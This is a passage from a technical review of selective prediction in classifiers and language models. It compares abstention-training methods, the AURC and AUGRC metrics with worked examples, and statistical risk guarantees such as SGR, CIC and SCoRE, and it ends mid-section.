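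TIAR also has the best reported F1 in five of six categories, but that count includes ties and categories where TIAR leads on only one of the two base models. In one category, Llama's gain from 95.8 to 97.9 comes from one fewer needless abstention on a very small data set. In three of the six categories for Llama, precision and recall moved in opposite directions, which a changed threshold would also produce. The study has no risk-coverage curve, which could show whether training did more than change the threshold.

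### Training the ranking itself

Luo and colleagues train the model to rank its answers, using a reward derived from the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is roughly the average selective risk over all coverage levels. Their method, RLSR, works like this:

1. The model answers each of 48 questions 32 times and states a confidence between 0 and 1 with every answer.
2. The algorithm pools all 1,536 answers and ranks them from least to most confident.
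3. Each answer gets a weight that grows with its rank. With only four answers, the weights would be 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 2.08.
4. A right answer earns its weight and a wrong answer loses it.
5. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for the same question.

The weights follow from how the area is calculated. With four answers, the most confident one is in the answered set at every coverage level. It makes up all of the set, then a half, a third and a quarter as coverage rises, and these shares add up to 2.08. The least confident answer is included only at full coverage, where it makes up a quarter of the set. The area on its own would only penalise errors, so Luo and colleagues added the reward for right answers to encourage higher confidence in them.

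If all 32 attempts at a question fail, a right-or-wrong reward gives them all the same score, but RLSR still gives a higher reward to the less confident ones. However, an answer with a chance $p$ of being right receives an average reward of its weight times $2p-1$, so the model does best by stating the highest possible confidence if $p$ is above 0.5 and the lowest possible otherwise. This would tend to push confidences to the extremes and blur the ranking among answers on the same side of 0.5.

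Luo and colleagues compared RLSR with the untrained model, RLVR (a right-or-wrong reward) and RLCR. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from a version of HotPotQA with some supporting paragraphs removed, and separately on 15,000 mathematics problems from BigMath. The table shows results from the HotPotQA training run. The in-domain columns average results on two versions of HotPotQA, and the others average results on six data sets covering facts, science, common sense and mathematics.

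| Training | In domain: area | Accuracy at $\alpha = 0.9$ | Accuracy at $\alpha = 0.5$ | Out of domain: area | Accuracy at $\alpha = 0.9$ | Accuracy at $\alpha = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 46.0% | 37.8% | 0.44 | 59.1% | 54.9% |
| RLVR | 0.56 | 45.5% | 41.8% | 0.47 | 52.6% | 53.1% |
| RLCR | 0.51 | 53.5% | 50.4% | 0.46 | 53.5% | 55.3% |
| RLSR | 0.44 | 66.0% | 57.2% | 0.41 | 62.0% | 59.5% |

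These comparisons hold the abstention rate fixed, so the curve itself shifted. Accuracy with no abstention was about the same for all three training methods, so RLSR's advantage comes from ranking its answers better. Training on BigMath gave smaller gains, with an in-domain area of 0.24 for RLSR, 0.26 for RLCR and 0.28 for RLVR.

The lead is less reliable outside the training domain. On GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions, the HotPotQA-trained model had a worse area than the untrained one (0.58 against 0.55). With 32 questions per batch instead of 48, RLSR's average out-of-domain area worsened to 0.47, the same as RLVR's, and its area on mathematics worsened from 0.30 to 0.49. Luo and colleagues suspect that the extra training steps made the model forget some mathematics. They didn't test the other methods at that batch size.

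A better confidence score can improve the trade-off as much as this training does. With self-consistency, the agreement among eight sampled answers, the RLVR model had an in-domain area of 0.37 (lower is better), compared with 0.44 for RLSR with stated confidence. An RLSR model trained and tested with self-consistency reached 0.35. Self-consistency therefore gave most of the benefit without the new reward, but it took eight times the computation per question.

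Luo and colleagues also tested the HotPotQA-trained models on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, with a target accuracy of 75%. Without abstaining, all three models were 57–59% accurate. With a threshold chosen on separate questions, RLSR answered 3.0% of the test questions and got 78.9% of them right. RLCR answered 1.4% and got 72.2% right, and RLVR couldn't reach the target at any threshold. RLSR answered only 38 questions, 30 of them correctly, which is too few to be confident that its true accuracy is above 75%.

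A lower average risk doesn't guarantee more coverage at any particular risk level. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead trains a model to maximize coverage while keeping selective risk within a chosen limit. Each limit corresponds to a confidence threshold. The model earns a reward for right answers with confidence above the threshold and wrong answers with confidence below it, and a penalty otherwise. Training with several limits at once keeps the confidence scores useful at more than one threshold.

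*SelectLLM* (Mao, Durand and colleagues, 2026) builds selective prediction into fine-tuning by optimising performance on the questions the model answers. It reportedly outperformed standard baselines significantly on TriviaQA, CommonsenseQA and MedConceptsQA, with better abstention and high accuracy. High accuracy alone could result from answering fewer questions.

### Announcing the payoffs in the prompt

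A prompt can also change how often a model abstains, without any training. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tells the model that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.4, equivalent to an abstention payoff of 0.7. The prompt also asks the model to state its confidence and lists five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. Whenever the model abstains, a second prompt makes it give its best guess, which shows whether the abstention was warranted.

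They compared this with a threshold on the model's stated confidence, set to give the same abstention rate. Both were tested on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure facts. The sensitivities below are calculated from their published rates.

| Model | Abstention rate | Selective accuracy, threshold | Selective accuracy, I-CALM | $d'$, threshold | $d'$, I-CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.44 | 67.7% | 64.5% | 1.34 | 1.22 |
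| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.29 | 67.0% | 67.8% | 0.98 | 1.17 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.55 | 42.9% | 48.5% | 0.70 | 1.34 |

I-CALM did worse than the threshold on GPT-5 mini, about the same on Gemini and clearly better on Llama. Zong and colleagues report that abstention quality improved by 28.7% on average, but the individual changes were −8%, +16% and +78%, so most of the improvement came from Llama. Llama's forced guesses were also slightly worse under I-CALM. With those guesses included, Llama got about 27% of all questions right, compared with 30% under the threshold.

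Their measure of abstention quality, $H - F$, can rise without any shift in the curve. In the ten-question example, it is 0.33 when the system abstains on two questions and 0.53 when it abstains on five. For GPT-5 mini, Zong and colleagues found that the results for all the prompt versions they tried lay near one common curve, so the prompt changed how often the model abstained but hardly affected how well it chose which questions to answer. When they raised the announced reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40, $H - F$ rose from 0.38 to 0.45, but the sensitivity $d'$ stayed at about 1.2.

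GPT-5 mini didn't follow the announced payoffs closely either. With 40 points for abstaining and 1 for a right answer, the best policy was never to answer, but it answered 68% of the questions it would have got right. With a penalty of 100 for a wrong answer, it should have answered only when more than 99% sure, but 42.5% of its answers were wrong, compared with 41.8% when the penalty was 1.

The effect of just giving a model permission to say "I don't know" varied widely. Gemini abstained on 30% of questions and did almost as well as with the I-CALM prompt, but GPT-5 mini abstained on 71% and Llama on 99.8%. Asking the model to state its confidence seems to limit over-abstention, since GPT-5 mini answered 56% of questions with the full I-CALM prompt and only 25% when Zong and colleagues removed that request.

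## Can one number summarise the whole curve?

Researchers who compare many systems usually reduce each curve to the area under it, as Luo and colleagues did for their trained models. The area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, is the average selective risk over all coverage levels, so lower is better. For $N$ marked answers sorted from most to least confident,

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k$$

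where $R_k$ is the error rate among the $k$ most confident answers.

Suppose a system gives five answers, and those ranked second and fifth by confidence are wrong. The error rates among its top one, two, three, four and five answers are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5. Their average, 0.297, is the AURC.

Franc and colleagues point out that AURC is the expected selective risk if someone picks the coverage uniformly at random, but few people choose their coverage that way. A clinic that will always answer at least 80% of its cases needs only the part of the curve from 80% to 100% coverage, while AURC averages over the whole curve.

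### Separating ranking from accuracy

AURC depends on how often the system is right and on how well its confidence score ranks the answers. With a random ranking, AURC equals the overall error rate $e$. For a perfect ranking, *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) gives the approximation

$$\text{AURC}^* \approx e + (1-e)\ln(1-e)$$

A system that is wrong on 30% of cases but ranks them perfectly by confidence has an AURC of about 0.05, the same as a system that is wrong on 5% of cases and ranks them at random. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) also points out that an ideal confidence score on one classifier can have the same AURC as a useless score on another.

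Two adjusted versions try to isolate the ranking:

$$\text{excess AURC} = \text{AURC} - \text{AURC}^*, \qquad \text{normalised AURC} = \frac{\text{AURC} - \text{AURC}^*}{e - \text{AURC}^*}$$

Excess AURC, which the 2018 paper introduced, is the extra risk from imperfect ranking, averaged over coverage. It still depends on accuracy. A random score is equally useless on both systems, but its excess AURC is 0.049 on the one with a 5% error rate and 0.25 on the one with a 30% error rate. The 2023 paper therefore proposed the normalised version, which is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one, whatever the error rate.

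In the five-answer example, a perfect ranking would put both errors last, for an AURC of 0.13. The excess is therefore 0.167, and the normalised AURC is 0.167/(0.4 − 0.13) = 0.62. (The logarithmic formula would give 0.094 instead of 0.13, because it suits large test sets.)

AURC can improve a lot while accuracy hardly changes. When Albzour and Lam averaged two models for reading cervical cells, AURC fell from 0.0045 to 0.0022 and was lower in all five test splits, but accuracy did not change significantly. Calibration got worse, as the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.025 to 0.034.

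### The weight on the most confident answers

Now suppose the first and fifth answers are wrong instead of the second and fifth. Only one error has moved, by one place, but AURC rises from 0.297 to 0.497. That is worse than the 0.4 of a random ranking, and the normalised AURC is 1.36. Yet the system ranks a right answer above a wrong one in three of the six possible pairs, which is exactly chance.

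The jump comes from the same steep weights that Luo and colleagues built into their training reward. An error in place $k$ adds $\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{1}{k} + \dots + \frac{1}{N}\right)$ to AURC. With 10,000 answers, a single error in first place adds about 0.00098, while 446 errors all ranked last would together add about 0.00101.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, trace the problem to selective risk itself. Selective risk is the right number for a patient who already has an answer, but they argue that it is the wrong one to average over thresholds, because it ignores the abstentions. They average the share of all cases that the system answers wrongly instead, which is the $E$ of Chow's theory. The result is the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve, or AUGRC:

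$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-A)\,a\,(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

Here $a$ is accuracy with no abstention, and $A$, often called AUROC, is the chance that a random right answer has a higher score than a random wrong one. AUGRC is the chance that a randomly drawn case is wrong and has a higher score than a second randomly drawn case. It lies between 0 and ½, and lower is better.

For errors in places 2 and 5, $a$ is 0.6 and $A$ is 4/6, so AUGRC is 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.16. The trapezoid rule gives the same area when applied to the wrong answers as a share of all five, which are 0, 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4 as coverage goes from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. For errors in places 1 and 5, AUGRC is 0.20, the value for a random ranking.

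| Place of the wrong answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount it adds to AURC | 0.457 | 0.257 | 0.157 | 0.090 | 0.040 |
| Amount it adds to AUGRC | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

AUGRC also determines the total reward averaged over all abstention rates, which is $(1+r)/2 - \text{AUGRC}$ at a fixed abstention payoff $r$. The system with the lower AUGRC therefore has the higher average reward at every payoff, although the average includes many abstention rates that nobody would choose.

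### How much the choice changes the winner

Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six image data sets by both AURC and AUGRC. The top three differed between the two measures on five of the six data sets. The researchers averaged the ranks over 500 random resamples of each test set, so the differences are unlikely to come from the particular test images.

Some of the change in rankings comes from tuning, because the training settings were chosen separately for each measure. The paper's appendix also ranks the methods on the original test sets with the same settings for both measures, chosen with AUGRC. In those rankings, the same three methods lead on four of the six data sets.

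AURC can amplify mistakes in the test labels. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, one method had higher accuracy and a better ranking than another but a worse AURC, because of a few confident errors on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

AUGRC is less useful for comparing two scores from the same classifier. Accuracy is then the same for both, so by the formula AUGRC and AUROC always rank the two scores in the same order. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), which studies selective prediction on rare diseases, confirmed the identity on its own data and so reported only AUROC.

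### Errors that do different amounts of harm

Both areas can be computed with graded losses, but most published values use a loss of 1 for every error. If the error in place 2 does ten times as much harm as the one in place 5, the harm-weighted AUGRC is 1.42. If the harms are reversed, it is 0.34. With a loss of 1 for each error, AUGRC is 0.16 in both cases.

*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a test of 15,000 questions built around this point. Language models picked which questions in each group of four would do the most and the least harm if answered wrongly, and a statistical model turned these choices into a penalty for each question. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses the question's penalty, and an unnecessary refusal loses 2. A model should therefore answer above a 50% chance of success if the penalty is 5, but only above 80% if it is 14, so ranking answers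 by confidence alone is no longer optimal.

UtilityAUC summarises the curve by keeping the highest-scored responses, replacing the rest with abstentions, and averaging the result over all cut-offs. It runs from 0 (the worst possible system) to 1 (the best). Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.823 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.730, although Sol got 75% of the answerable questions right and Gemini 62%.

Much of that difference probably comes from how often each model refused when it should have, and has little to do with harm or ranking. Half of the questions call for a refusal because they rest on a false premise or lack information, and Gemini refused 92% of these while Sol refused 62%. The score that ranks the responses is 1 for any answer and 0 for a refusal, so the comparison doesn't test whether a model is more confident in its better answers.

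### What a test set estimates

An AURC from a test set is an estimate of a value for the whole population of cases. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, define that value as follows. Draw a case at random, set the threshold at its confidence score, compute the selective risk over the population, and average over all such draws. They prove that this equals a weighted error rate:

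$$\text{AURC} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\ln(1-G)\cdot \text{loss}\big]$$

$G$ is the share of the population whose confidence is no higher than this case's. AURC gives a case a weight of 0.69 at median confidence, 2.3 at the 90th percentile and 4.6 at the 99th, with no upper limit. The weights average 1, so AURC is the error rate with more weight on confident cases. AUGRC is $\mathbb{E}[G \cdot \text{loss}]$, so its weight never exceeds 1.

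Nobody knows $G$ exactly, so Zhou and colleagues study two estimates of the weight. Both depend on an answer's rank $i$, which runs from 1 for the least confident answer to $n$ for the most confident. The first estimate is $H_n - H_{n-i}$, where $H_n = 1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1n$, and it reproduces the usual AURC formula. The second, $-\ln\left(1 - \frac{i}{n+1}\right)$, is always smaller. With five answers, if the second and fifth most confident are wrong, it gives an AURC of 0.256 instead of 0.297. If the first and fifth are wrong, it gives 0.395 instead of 0.497.

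In small samples, both weights tend to be too high for doubtful cases and too low for confident ones. In a sample of five, for example, no weight can exceed 2.28, however confident the case. Zhou and colleagues prove that the error of both estimates shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln(n)/n}$. The abstract gives a much faster rate, $\sqrt{\ln(n)}/n$, which the proof doesn't support. On image and product-review data, both estimates approached the AURC of the full test set as the samples grew from 8 to 1,024 answers.

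Franc and colleagues proposed SELE, a simpler quantity for training confidence scores, in which the weight is $i/n$, and claimed that AURC is never more than twice SELE. Zhou and colleagues disprove this with a counterexample. If only the most confident of five answers is wrong, AURC is 0.457 and twice SELE is 0.40.

SELE is an unreliable estimate of AURC, but it is almost exactly AUGRC, differing only by the error rate divided by $2n$. Training with SELE therefore comes close to minimising AUGRC.

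### Why published areas often don't compare

Papers compute AURC in different ways, and the differences can be larger than the effects they report:

- **The starting point.** Albzour and Lam use the trapezoid rule from a coverage of $1/n$ upwards and divide by the width of that range. For the five answers, this gives 0.321 for errors in places 2 and 5 and 0.446 for places 1 and 5.
- **Ties.** If the top two answers have the same score and one is wrong, AURC is 0.297 or 0.497 depending on which one the software happens to list first. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of confidence scores for image classification, averages over the possible orders, which gives 0.397.
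- **The range of coverage.** *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) tried to reproduce a published AURC and couldn't tell what range it covered. Two signals had the same AURC, as they would if the area stopped at 73.7% coverage. But the paper's AURC for a perfect ranking was 0.068, and an area that stopped there would give about 0.01. By the formula above, the full curve would give 0.079, so neither range fits.
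- **The direction.** Khallaf and Sharoff (2026), in *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, use a normalised area in which higher is better, beside a plain one in which lower is better.

Khallaf and Sharoff compared uncertainty scores on nine measures of quality for a classifier that separates simple from complex sentences in several languages. The best score often depended on which measure they used.

### Summaries tied to an operating point

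Someone who knows the coverage they need can report the selective risk at that coverage. Abdaljalil and colleagues give the risk at 80% and 90% coverage beside AURC, and *ShiftGuard* adds 50% and 70%. Someone with a limit on risk can instead report the highest coverage that keeps risk within that limit. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which studies identifying molecules from mass spectra, does this for a range of limits and checks on held-out data that the risk stays within each one.

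Here are both kinds of summary for the five-answer example, with two more placements of the errors.

| Places of the two errors | AURC | Normalised AURC | AUGRC | Risk at 40% coverage | Risk at 80% coverage | Highest coverage with risk at most 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 (perfect ranking) | 0.130 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.25 | 80% |
| 3 and 4 | 0.247 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.50 | 40% |
| 2 and 5 | 0.297 | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 80% |
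| 1 and 5 | 0.497 | 1.36 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 80% |

At 80% coverage, the ranking with errors in places 1 and 5 has the same risk as the perfect ranking, although its AURC is almost four times as high. The ranking with errors in places 3 and 4 has a lower AURC than both rankings below it, but twice their risk at 80% coverage.

The last column also depends on the search method. With errors in places 2 and 5, risk rises to 50% at 40% coverage and falls to 25% at 80%. A search that increases coverage until risk first exceeds the limit would stop at 20% coverage.

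Such disagreements also occur in real tests. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), which studies how to measure uncertainty separately for each class, found that a policy can have a good area because it does best at 50–70% coverage, yet do worse than its rivals at 80%. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, on a task that links medical terms to database entries, one score did better over the whole curve while the other did better by 8.2 percentage points at the chosen operating point, though neither lead was statistically clear.

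### Locating the gap to an ideal curve

Rabanser and Papernot note that excess AURC is the area between a system's accuracy curve and the perfect-ranking curve. They suggest looking at the gap between the curves at each coverage instead of only the total area, and they bound this gap in terms of the five causes described earlier.

In the ten-question example, suppose again that the system has swapped the scores of the questions with a 0.35 and a 0.70 chance of success. At a coverage of 0.6, its accuracy is 0.667, compared with 0.725 for Chow's rule and 0.858 for a perfect ranker. The swapped scores account for 0.058 of the 0.192 gap between the system and the perfect ranker, and a better confidence score could recover that part. The other 0.133 remains even under Chow's rule.

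Rabanser and Papernot's bound doesn't divide the gap in this way, because its terms can add up to more than the gap. With correct ranking, the noise term alone is 0.275 at this coverage, about twice the actual gap. More generally, the noise in the answered cases and the extra errors of an imperfect classifier add up to the selective risk, which is at least as large as the gap because no ranker can exceed 100% accuracy. So a large term in the bound doesn't show that its cause accounts for much of the gap.

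Rabanser and Papernot change one cause at a time in their experiments. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, averaging five separately trained networks reduced excess AURC the most, while rescaling the scores hardly changed it. They also warn against calibration methods that sort scores into a few bins, because all the cases in a bin then tie and the system chooses among them at random.

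To check for ranking errors, they suggest training a second model to predict whether the classifier's answer is right. If it does this better than the confidence score does, the ranking can still improve. They acknowledge that the causes interact, since a larger model often improves both accuracy and ranking, and that their analysis covers only right-or-wrong scoring.

### Two curves with the same area

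Suppose system A is 80% accurate and its confidence score is useless, so its selective risk is 0.2 at every coverage. System B is 70% accurate but ranks its answers well, and its selective risk at coverage $c$ is $0.1 + 0.2c$. The curves cross at a coverage of 0.5, and both systems have an AURC of 0.2.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective risk at 25% coverage | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Selective risk at 90% coverage | 0.20 | 0.28 |
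| AURC | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Normalised AURC | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| AUGRC | 0.100 | 0.117 |

B does better on normalised AURC because it has the better confidence score, and A does better on AUGRC because it gives fewer wrong answers averaged over all coverage levels. Two curves that cross can also have the same AUGRC. For example, AUGRC is 0.16 both when the errors are in places 2 and 5 and when they are in places 3 and 4.

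The choice of summary should therefore follow from the decision it has to support:

- To choose a system for a known workload, compare selective risk at that coverage. A hospital that must answer 90% of cases should choose A.
- To meet a limit on errors, compare the highest coverage that stays within the limit. With a limit of 15%, B can answer 25% of cases and A none.
- To compare whole systems when nobody knows the coverage yet, use AUGRC. If only some coverage levels are realistic, Traub and colleagues suggest taking the area over that range alone.
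- To compare confidence scores on one classifier, use AUROC, or normalised AURC if confident errors deserve extra weight. Across classifiers with different error rates, raw and excess AURC can mislead.
- To decide whether abstaining is worthwhile at all, compare total reward at a stated payoff. B's best reward is higher than A's only if an abstention is worth between about 0.78 and 0.9.

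## How well can the curve be estimated from limited or missing outcomes?

The more a system abstains, the fewer answers there are for estimating its accuracy. If it abstains on 90% of 1,000 marked cases, only 100 answers remain. If 90 of those are correct, the estimated selective accuracy is 0.9 with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/100} = 0.03$, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 0.84 to 0.96.

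Total reward is much less uncertain. The answered cases contribute $(1-\alpha)S = 0.09$ to it, and the factor of 0.1 shrinks their error to 0.003. With $N$ marked cases and a fixed abstention rate, the standard errors are

$$\text{selective accuracy: } \sqrt{\frac{S(1-S)}{(1-\alpha)N}}, \qquad \text{contribution to reward: } \sqrt{\frac{(1-\alpha)\,S(1-S)}{N}}$$

Here they are for 1,000 cases if selective accuracy is 0.9 throughout.

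| Abstention rate | Answers | Standard error of selective accuracy | Standard error of the answered cases' contribution to reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 0.013 | 0.007 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 0.030 | 0.003 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.095 | 0.001 |

Unlike the uncertainty in total reward, the uncertainty in the gain over never abstaining comes entirely from the abstentions, because the answered cases earn the same under both policies and cancel. If the system would have been right on half of the 900 cases it skipped, the standard error of the gain is $0.9 \times \sqrt{0.25/900} = 0.015$, five times the 0.003 above. Estimating the gain also requires knowing whether the withheld answers were correct. That information is available in a test set but usually not for a system in use.

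### Choosing a threshold on separate data

Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of cases but its confidence score is useless. Someone sorts the test cases from most to least confident and sets the threshold just above the first error. On average, nine right answers come before that error, so the classifier appears to be 100% accurate above the threshold. On new cases above the same threshold, it is only 90% accurate. A better score reduces this overestimate but doesn't remove it, so a threshold's accuracy has to be measured on cases that weren't used to set it.

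Measuring risk on separate data removes the bias but not the chance error. If the risk measured on held-out cases exactly equals the target, the true risk is above the target about half the time. *When should we trust the annotation?* gives this as the reason for using a procedure with a statistical guarantee.

A target abstention rate is easier to transfer, because setting the threshold for it requires no marks and every case helps to locate the quantile. If 2,000 cases set the threshold and another 2,000 test it, chance alone makes the achieved rate miss a target of 0.5 by about 1.3 percentage points on average. In the random-split test described earlier, the achieved rates were also close to their targets. Measuring the accuracy at that threshold still requires marks, and only the answered cases contribute to the estimate.

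### Selection with Guaranteed Risk

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* introduced a procedure called Selection with Guaranteed Risk (SGR). It takes a trained classifier, any confidence score, a target risk $\varepsilon$, a small failure probability $\delta$, and $m$ marked cases that the classifier didn't train on. It then works like this:

1. Sort the cases by confidence and set the threshold at the score of the middle one.
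2. Count the answers and the errors at or above the threshold.
3. Compute an upper bound on the true selective risk from these counts.
4. If the bound is below the target, lower the threshold to answer more. Otherwise raise it.
5. Repeat, halving the remaining range each time. After $\lceil \log_2 m \rceil$ rounds, return the last threshold and its bound.

With $w$ errors in $n$ answers, the bound is the value of $b$ that solves

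$$\sum_{j=0}^{w} \binom{n}{j}\, b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \frac{\delta}{\lceil \log_2 m \rceil}$$

The left side is the chance of seeing $w$ errors or fewer if the true risk were $b$. The right side splits $\delta$ among the rounds, since a lucky sample could make the risk look too low in any of them. With no errors, the left side is $(1-b)^n$. For 1,000 marked cases and a $\delta$ of 0.05, each of the ten rounds gets 0.005. Certifying a risk of at most 5% then takes 104 answers without an error, and certifying at most 1% takes 528.

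With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the marked cases, the true selective risk is no higher than the returned bound. This guarantee assumes that the marked cases and future cases are drawn independently from the same distribution. It holds even if the score is poor, but the returned bound can then be well above the target.

The paper tested SGR on CIFAR-10 photographs with a $\delta$ of 0.001, using about 5,000 images to set the threshold and another 5,000 to check it. With a target error rate of 1%, the system answered 78.6% of the new images and got 0.92% of those wrong, compared with about 6.5% when it answered everything. But the published bounds look too tight. The system made about 31 errors in 3,911 answers on the images that set the threshold, for which the formula gives a bound of about 1.5%, not the reported 0.99%. Certifying 1% with that many answers would allow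 at most 17 errors, so the true coverage at this guarantee must be lower than 78.6%.

The proof also has a gap, because it treats the thresholds that the search visits as fixed in advance, when the search uses the marks to choose every threshold after the first. This probably matters little if the true risk falls steadily as the threshold rises. A safe fix is to split $\delta$ among all $m$ possible thresholds. With 5,000 cases and a $\delta$ of 0.001, this raises the number of error-free answers needed to certify a risk of 1% from 943 to 1,535.

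### Newer guarantees for language models

*COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) applies the same exact bound, usually called the Clopper–Pearson bound, to question answering. Its guarantee has the same form as SGR's and also assumes independent draws. COIN picks the threshold that lets the model answer the most questions while the bound stays within the target. Wang and colleagues report that it kept more correct answers than conformal alignment, an earlier method that compares each new case with the whole calibration set (the marked cases used to set the threshold).

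Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, use the same bound in a method called CIC. They also try Hoeffding's bound, a simpler formula that adds a margin of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2n}$ to the measured risk. Their theorem requires $K$ candidate thresholds fixed in advance and assigns each one $\delta/K$ of the allowed failure probability $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, CIC either returns a threshold that meets the target or reports that it found none.

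Their experiments used a different rule, which tries every calibration score as a threshold and gives each the full $\delta$. They justify this by arguing that risk changes almost steadily with the threshold, so CIC can test the thresholds in order. This is valid only if testing stops at the first failure, but the published algorithm continues and keeps the last threshold that passes, so the theorem doesn't cover the experimental results. The theorem also assumes only exchangeability, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information, but its proof needs the stronger assumption of independent draws.

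This table shows the coverage CIC reached on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, over 100 random splits of the data. The scores measure how much ten sampled answers to a question differ in meaning.

| Model | Error rate with no abstention | Coverage at a 5% target, exact bound | Splits with no threshold at 5%, exact bound | Coverage at a 10% target, exact bound | Coverage at a 10% target, Hoeffding |
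|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5% | 72% | 0 | 94% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 62% | 0 | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5% | 39% | 4 | 83% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 24% | 34 | 52% | 38% |
| Vicuna-7B | 16.9% | 30% | 99 | 57% | 43% |

At the 5% error target, Hoeffding's bound yielded no threshold in any split for six of the seven models tested. With no errors and $\delta = 0.05$, certifying an error rate of at most 5% takes 600 answers with Hoeffding's bound and 59 with the exact bound.

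Under CIC's guarantee, a split with no threshold counts as a success. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, CIC found a threshold for Vicuna-13B at the 5% target in only 14 of 100 splits, and the average error rate in those was 5.5%. When a threshold is rarely found, it tends to be in splits whose calibration data have unusually few errors by chance.

### Guarantees that hold on average

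*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) gives a weaker guarantee that allows higher coverage. Its method, SCoRE, has two versions and works for any loss between 0 and 1, so it can penalize a slightly wrong medical report less than a badly wrong one.

One version of SCoRE limits the average loss over all cases, with abstentions counted as 0. For right-or-wrong scoring, this is the share of all cases that the system answers wrongly, which is Chow's $E$. To decide on a new case, SCoRE adds up the losses of all calibration cases whose confidence is at least as high, adds 1 for the largest loss the new case could have, and divides by $n+1$, where $n$ is the number of calibration cases. It answers if the result is at most $\varepsilon$. With 999 calibration cases and a target of 5%, it answers if the calibration cases with at least as much confidence contain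 49 errors or fewer. The new case is equally likely to be any of the 1,000 cases, and the answered ones have a total loss of at most 50, so its expected loss is at most 5%.

This doesn't limit selective risk. A system that answers 10% of cases and gets half of them wrong still meets the 5% target.

The other version limits the average loss per answer in a batch of $m$ new cases. It gives each case an e-value, a nonnegative number whose product with the case's unknown loss averages at most 1, so a high e-value is evidence of a low loss. SCoRE then answers the largest group of cases whose e-values are all at least $m/(\varepsilon k)$, where $k$ is the size of the group. Each answered case's loss is at most $\varepsilon k/m$ times the product of its loss and its e-value. Adding these bounds over the batch and dividing by $k$ gives an expected average loss of at most $\varepsilon$.

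Both versions assume exchangeable cases. If the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and outcomes doesn't, SCoRE can reweight the calibration cases to match. The guarantee then holds exactly if the weights are known, but only approximately if they are estimated.

The guarantees hold only on average over many calibration sets, so the threshold from one set can have a risk above the target. A batch with no answers counts as zero loss, so a system that answers nothing in half of its batches and has a 10% risk in the others meets a 5% target.

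The next table compares the methods on a calibration set of 1,000 marked cases, 500 of them above the threshold, with a risk target of 5%. A method that allows fewer errors needs a higher threshold, which lowers coverage.

| Method | Errors allowed in 500 answers | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Match the measured risk to the target | 25 | None |
| SCoRE, per-answer version, right-or-wrong losses | 24 | Risk at most 5% on average |
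| Exact bound, one threshold fixed in advance | 16 | Risk at most 5% with 95% probability |
| Exact bound with SGR's ten rounds | 12 | The same, apart from the gap in the proof |
| Hoeffding's bound, one threshold | Can't certify 5% | The same, where it finds a threshold |

(The SCoRE row assumes that the system also answers half of the new batch and uses a slight variant that Bai and Jin give for right-or-wrong losses.)

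In simulations with 1,000 calibration cases, Bai and Jin found that SCoRE answered far more cases than methods based on Hoeffding's and similar bounds. Part of the difference comes from the choice of comparison, because those bounds are loose and the methods that use them aim at a stronger guarantee. The basic version of SCoRE for batches kept risk well below the target. Dividing the e-values by a random number between 0 and 1 brings the risk closer to the target and keeps the guarantee, but whether the system answers a case can then depend on the random draw.

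### The cost of learning when to abstain

These methods set the threshold of an already trained system. *Answer or Abstain* (Jiang, 2026) instead studies how many training examples a system needs to learn both what to answer and when to abstain. It uses the confidence-target scheme described earlier, in which a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points at a target of $t$. An abstention therefore scores 1 point less than a correct answer, and an error scores $K = 1/(1-t)$ points less.

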